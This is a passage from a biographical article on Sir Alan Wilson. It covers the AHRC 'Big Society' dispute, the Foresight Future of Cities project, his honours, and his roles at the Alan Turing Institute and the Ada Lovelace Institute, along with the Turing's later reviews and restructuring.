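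The council's attempt to use the government's language caused it serious trouble in 2011. Its delivery plan, which set out how it would spend its budget, had been published the previous December and referred five times to the "Big Society", the Conservatives' 2010 campaign slogan, which David Cameron had since made government policy. One paragraph said that a research programme called Connected Communities would enable the council "to contribute to the government's initiatives on localism and the 'Big Society'". On 27 March *The Observer* reported that officials had made the council's funding conditional on such research. The historian Peter Mandler, quoted in support, later said that the paper had misquoted him, as Research Professional News' *AHRC will not remove Big Society from its delivery plan* noted.

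The council completely denied the story. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *AHRC and the Big Society* (2011), it said that nobody had instructed or pressured it. It had been developing Connected Communities with four other research councils since 2008, two years before the Big Society. A spokesman said the plan used the phrase to help policymakers understand the programme. The council also pointed out that Connected Communities would get only 1% of its budget in 2011–12 and that academic reviewers would still choose the projects.

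Many academics found this explanation worse than the accusation. Thom Brooks, a philosopher at Newcastle who organised a petition against the wording, said in *Delete 'Big Society'* (Jump, 2011) that if the council had used the slogan to get more money, the government would not need to apply pressure. In a letter, 188 academics called it "all the more craven" if the council had volunteered. Others invoked the Haldane principle, a British convention that researchers, not ministers, decide which projects to fund.

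Rick Rylance, the council's chief executive, replied that researching a policy was very different from promoting it. In *Unsound caricature* (Times Higher Education, 2011), he added that the Big Society had been public policy, and no longer just a party slogan, since May 2010. Rylance was right that scholars can study a policy without supporting it, but Brooks, who had no objection to that, was complaining about the word "contribute". In *Reviewing politics* (New Statesman, 2011), Brooks pointed out that the plan also aspired to make a "contribution" to "the 'Big Society' agenda". Rylance's distinction does not really explain why a research council should want to do that.

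David Willetts, the minister responsible, denied that ministers had intervened, and in May he wrote in Times Higher Education that research councils might want to reflect on "the hazards of referring at all to current political slogans". By June the petition had nearly 4,000 signatures, and more than 30 learned societies supported it. Rylance still thought a change to the plan "highly unlikely". Jump (2011) reported in *AHRC Big Society row deepens as 42 peer reviewers pull out* that 42 academics resigned on 27 June from the council's peer review college, the pool of about 1,300 people who assess applications.

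Wilson seems to have left most of the arguing to Rylance. Iain Pears, a critic of the council, wrote in *AHRC again* (2011) that Wilson did not see why people were getting worked up. This is a critic's paraphrase, but it is consistent with the council's refusal to change the text. The dispute did not damage Wilson's standing with the government. In September Willetts called him a successful chair and reappointed him until November 2015, though he left in 2013, according to the British Academy's *Sir Alan Wilson FBA*.

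### The future of cities

Wilson's next public post was much closer to his research. In June 2013 the Government Office for Science launched one of its Foresight projects, which are long-range studies for policymakers. The project covered how British cities work and how they would need to change by 2065. Wilson chaired the eight academics and consultants who guided it. They commissioned papers from outside experts on the past 50 years as well as the next 50, and other academics reviewed the papers anonymously. Wilson's group and the project's staff also held seminars and workshops in more than 25 cities, six of which ran their own foresight projects.

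The main report, the Government Office for Science's *Future of Cities* (2016), found that British cities had started growing again after a long decline. The 64 largest urban areas lost 300,000 people between 1981 and 1991, but gained 2.4 million between 2001 and 2011, nearly 60% of the country's growth. The population of 63 of them was projected to grow by 17.7% by 2036, compared with 12.3% in the rest of the country, and to age more slowly.

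Smaller cities had done better economically than larger ones over the previous 30 years. This complicates the usual case for concentrating investment in a few big cities, which rests on their higher productivity. The Government Office for Science's *Future of Cities* report on research priorities, a companion volume by Wilson's group, pointed out that productivity often grows fastest in small and medium-sized cities, and that economic models take too little account of the costs of size, such as expensive land and housing. It left open whether governments should back a few large cities or many smaller ones.

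In the same volume, Wilson's group concluded that long-term forecasting of cities is impossible and that planners should compare possible futures instead. Wilson had spent 50 years modelling cities, and this conclusion agrees with his later models, in which one city can have many possible end states. The group still wanted planners to use models to test whether a desirable future was achievable and to work out how to avoid a bad one. Its first recommendation for research was to apply existing methods to British cities, because planners did not routinely use them. Wilson wrote in the foreword that the work would have value only if the people who run and plan cities took it up.

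The British Academy dates his chairmanship to 2013–15, but the reports came out in 2016, and the Government Office for Science's *Future of cities lead expert group* gives May 2016 as the end of the project. Sources also disagree about when Wilson began chairing the Home Office Science Advisory Council, which advises Britain's interior ministry. The British Academy gives 2016, but Routledge's *Alan Wilson*, an author page that lists a book as due in 2015, already calls him the council's chair, so he must have started earlier. In 2016 he became chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute.

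### Honours

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Wilson a fellow in 1994. He received a knighthood in 2001 for services to higher education, while still at Leeds. The Royal Society, the national academy of science, elected him in 2006, and its profile lists him under both mathematics and human geography.

Geographers had honoured him well before that. The Royal Geographical Society gave him its Gill Memorial Award in 1978, eight years after the headline about his lack of qualifications, and its Founder's Medal in 1992. The Association of American Geographers honoured him in 1987, and the International Geographical Union and the Regional Science Association both gave him awards in 2004. In 2017 the University of London's School of Advanced Study announced an honorary degree for him, and he said he was particularly touched that it recognised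 his work for the arts and humanities.

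## The Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and his views on AI, from 2016

When Wilson became its chief executive, the Alan Turing Institute was about a year old and worked only on data science, which combines statistics, computing, mathematics and subject knowledge to draw conclusions from large bodies of data. The idea for the institute went back to 2013, when the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, sent him a letter called "The Age of Algorithms". According to a government case study, *How expert advice inspired the national centre for data science* (2026), the council used the letter to propose a national centre and suggest naming it after Alan Turing, the wartime codebreaker and computing pioneer. The government announced £42 million for the centre in 2014.

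The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) held a competition for university partners and chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick from more than 20 applicants. Together they founded the institute in 2015, in the British Library in London, with Andrew Blake as its first director. The highly critical essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) describes how academics who joined kept their university posts and often gave the Turing no more than a couple of days a week. At Leeds, by contrast, Wilson had run an organisation that employed its own academics.

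Sources differ on Wilson's title. Some call him the founding chief executive, while the University of Oslo, in a notice about his successor, called him the interim one. Blake was already director when Wilson arrived, so Wilson joined an existing institute, apparently in a new post. "Interim" may describe how the job began, but he held it for two years and calls himself chief executive, without qualification, in his own slides. *Alan Turing Institute* (2018), a blog's copy of an old encyclopaedia entry, dates his appointment to October 2016. That is a weak source, but the date fits an announcement of 3 September 2018 by the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018), which he went on to chair, that he had been in the job for two years. The statistician Adrian Smith succeeded him that autumn as both director and chief executive.

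### A wider remit and a larger network

The institute took on artificial intelligence in 2017. In a profile it wrote for The Conversation, *Alan Turing Institute*, it said it had "added" AI to its remit because of a government recommendation. A later profile, MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, says the institute only clarified its remit, because of a "stakeholder recommendation". The earlier wording is probably more accurate, since the government had set up the institute for data science.

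Eight more universities joined in 2018. Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle and Queen Mary University of London were announced first, and Wilson said in a statement published by the Oxford Mathematical Institute that the network was growing "in recognition of our role as a national institute". According to the University of Birmingham (2018), there were six newcomers by January 2018, including Birmingham itself. Exeter, Bristol and Southampton also joined. The five founding universities were all in the south of England, the Midlands or Scotland, so the expansion gave the institute its first partners in the north of England.

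*How not to build an AI Institute* calculates that in 2019, after Wilson had stepped down as chief executive, the five founders paid in £5 million and got £9.8 million back in grants, while the newer members paid in £8 million and got back less than £4 million. It attributes the gap to the original arrangement, which made the founders both customers and suppliers of the institute and gave them most of the seats on its board. The figures alone don't prove favouritism, because the founders are large research universities that had a three-year head start and would probably have won more than an equal share in any fair competition.

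### Eight challenges

Early in 2018 Wilson went to Exeter to introduce the institute to its new partner. His slides, *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*, are the fullest record of its work while he ran it. The institute had 145 Turing Fellows, mostly established academics on loan, and 19 research fellows at an earlier stage of their careers. It also had 64 doctoral students (17 of them on short placements), 19 interns, more than 50 visiting researchers and a business team of 50. Only 13 people were software engineers or data scientists, so most of the institute's expertise came from people with other commitments.

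Wilson organised the research around eight challenges. The table gives his wording for each, with an example from the same slides.

| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Revolutionise healthcare | Analysing a national register of cystic fibrosis patients |
| Deliver safer, smarter engineering | Studying a 3D-printed steel bridge built for a canal in Amsterdam |
| Manage security in an insecure world | Predicting which places are at risk of conflict |
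| Shine a light on the economy | Measuring flows of goods and services between and within countries |
| Make machine decisions fair, transparent, and ethical | Finding bias in algorithms |
| Design computers for the next generation of algorithms | Teaching computers to recognise tumour cells, with Intel and Warwick |
| Supercharge research in science and humanities | Automating the handling of data from the Diamond Light Source, a large X-ray facility |
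| Foster government innovation | Modelling Britain's transport networks |

The bridge project used a "digital twin", a computer model of a real object that engineers update with measurements of that object. The engineers planned to use it to track the bridge's performance and improve the design of later printed structures. The transport model, Quant, was the closest of these projects to Wilson's own urban models. Its road network alone had 3.5 million points and 8.4 million links between them. Wilson presented Quant alongside the National Infrastructure Commission's interest in a digital twin and the future of cities.

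Wilson worked on the conflict project himself, with Weisi Guo of Warwick and funding from the institute's defence and security programme. They treated cities as a network and looked for places with high centrality, which broadly means that many of the connections between other places pass through them. According to Wilson's slide, these places "correspond to conflict". There are plausible reasons for this, since armies want to hold crossroads and rival groups are more likely to meet there, but the pattern falls well short of a forecast. Central places also tend to have more people and more reporters, so they would have more recorded violence even if centrality had nothing to do with its cause. A convincing test would be whether centrality can predict future conflicts better than a simple guess based on population and past violence. On the slide, Wilson presented prediction as an open question.

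The work on bias included a method called counterfactual fairness, which researchers presented in 2017 at a leading conference on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a person). Suppose a bank's program refuses loans to people from certain postcodes. Deleting ethnicity from the data won't make the program fair if ethnicity affects where people can live, because the postcode still partly indicates ethnicity. Under the counterfactual test, a decision is fair if the program would have made the same one had the applicant belonged to another ethnic group, with the postcode and everything else that depends on ethnicity changed to match. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the analyst has to assume what causes what, and two reasonable analysts may disagree about whether the same program is fair.

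### His views on data science and AI

Wilson's public statements on AI from these years are short, and he made most of them while promoting an institution. His clearest view was that data science should bring subjects together. In his 2017 interview with Times Higher Education, he described his job as combining big data, growing computer power and AI into "the new interdisciplinary coalition that is 'data science'". His Exeter slides listed ethics alongside computer science, statistics and engineering. They also included machine learning and AI as one of seven methods and themes, with others including the study of human behaviour and the mathematical modelling of complex systems, his own speciality.

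Wilson thought that convening coalitions was much of the point of a national institute. He wanted the Turing to bring together Britain's data scientists and help lead the national conversation, as well as doing research. As evidence that this worked, he quoted Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist and Turing Fellow, to his Exeter audience. Crowcroft had said the institute guaranteed him meetings with researchers he would not readily encounter at home. This is weak evidence, because Wilson was promoting the institute. But Crowcroft still praised its convening power in *Ten Years of Turing* (Crowcroft, December 2025), when he had no institution to promote and many complaints. He thought it especially good for obtaining data, for doctoral internships and for the Data Study Groups, in which researchers spend about a week on problems brought by outside organisations.

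In his slides, Wilson defined the aim of AI as "augmenting human intelligence". One slide quoted Turing's 1950 question, "Can machines think?", but the projects that followed were about helping people to do their jobs. In healthcare, Wilson described doctors working with "augmented intelligence", using machine learning to help with diagnosis and treatment plans. This aim is attractive, but it does not cover his whole programme. His fifth challenge concerned decisions that machines make, and a program that turns down a loan without consulting anyone replaces a bank manager's judgement. Wilson wanted such decisions to be "fair, transparent, and ethical". The slides list work on privacy, on bias and on whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, but they do not cover what he would do when these aims conflict, such as when the most accurate program is also the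 hardest to explain.

He gave a public lecture on similar themes in New Zealand in June 2018. Victoria University of Wellington's summary, *Data science and artificial intelligence* (2018), repeats several of the eight challenges almost word for word and is optimistic about all of them.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence investigated AI in 2017. Its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* shows that the Alan Turing Institute sent Mark Briers, who directed its defence and security programme, and that Wilson did not give oral evidence. Briers told the committee that he had seen no evidence of AI in the malicious software attacking companies, but expected this to change within five to ten years. He thought states would develop AI-based malicious software first and other attackers would get it later.

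The same committee heard from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about machines far more intelligent than people, so the subject was already part of the public debate. No statement by Wilson has been found on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. His views on both are therefore unknown.

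### The Ada Lovelace Institute

Wilson's next job was to set up an organisation devoted to his fifth challenge. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research on social policy, had committed £5 million over five years to the Ada Lovelace Institute, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician. The institute's mission was to make data and AI work for people and society. It would gather evidence on how these technologies affect different groups, bring people together to discuss the ethical issues and define good practice. The Turing was one of its founding partners, along with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and several others. Wilson had already mentioned a partnership with Nuffield on a "Convention for Data Ethics" in his Exeter slides, probably an early version of the same plan.

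The foundation appointed Wilson executive chair in September 2018, and he started immediately, a few weeks before leaving the Turing. He was to lead an 18-month development phase, and his first task was to recruit a director and a board, which would decide the institute's strategy. Wilson wanted board members from different sectors and disciplines, including philosophy, social science, regulation and civil society. He said their diversity should reflect the institute's mission to "convene diverse voices", which was much the same role he had wanted for the Turing.

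Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, welcomed Wilson as a long-standing advocate of understanding the social and ethical implications of AI. She already knew him as a member of the Banking Standards Board, which she chaired. He also still chaired the Home Office's scientific advisory council. An institute meant to examine how governments and companies use data was therefore starting under someone with close ties to both. Those connections were presumably part of his appeal, since the institute had no staff or reputation, and choosing a varied board was a sensible way to make it less dependent on him. The computer scientist Wendy Hall took over as chair in 2020, at about the time the development phase was due to end.

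### Later work at the Turing

Wilson remained at the Turing as Director of Special Projects. His main responsibility was AI for Science and Government, a research programme that began in 2018 with a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021), Adrian Smith wrote that Wilson had been "instrumental in securing" the grant and thanked him for his key role in the programme. He also reported that EPSRC's mid-term review of the programme had been positive.

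The programme was broad, like Wilson's eight challenges. It paid half the cost of a £600,000 project with biologists in Norwich, who wanted to use machine learning to study subjects such as crop yields and how germs attack plants. It also funded research with the Met Office, the national weather service, on how climate change affects farming. In Wilson's last year in charge, it began three larger projects of two years each. One used the experience of COVID-19 to help governments prepare for future shocks, another linked digital twins of everything from vehicles to whole cities, and the third dealt with the environment.

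Crowcroft complained that money had arrived either "in dribs and drabs" or in amounts too big to manage. His example of the second was AI for Science and Government, the grant that Smith credited Wilson with winning. Crowcroft does not mention Wilson, and he mainly criticises how the government funds research.

Wilson stepped down from the programme in March 2021. By then he was an honorary professor at University College London, where he had held his chair until 2018, according to Digital4Planning's *Professor Sir Alan Wilson FRS FBA FAcSS*. He has also had a role at the London Interdisciplinary School, a new institution that teaches students to approach problems with methods from several subjects.

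### The Turing since Wilson

In 2024 an independent panel reviewed the institute's first five years and found clear value in its work, but called its governance a "hindrance" to its national role, Times Higher Education reported. The government gave it another £100 million that year. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to its board proposing a shift to national security, defence and sovereign capability, a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute*. The same month a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September. Critics also accused the institute of missing the rise of large language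 models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Crowcroft recalled that Edinburgh had lost a chance to build the first one about ten years earlier because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of text. He traced many of the institute's problems to its "daft" original set-up, which predates Wilson's time there, and said he would have included every university from the first day.

In April 2026 a review for UKRI found clear evidence of scientific excellence at the institute but concluded that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, much narrower than Wilson's eight challenges. George Williamson, who had run the government unit that makes equipment for the intelligence agencies, became chief executive that year. In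 an October interview, covered in Stan's *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026), Williamson made resilience the institute's main focus and argued that Britain needs some AI that no foreign government or company can switch off. He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some in the industry put on the risk of human extinction. On 30 November a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026).
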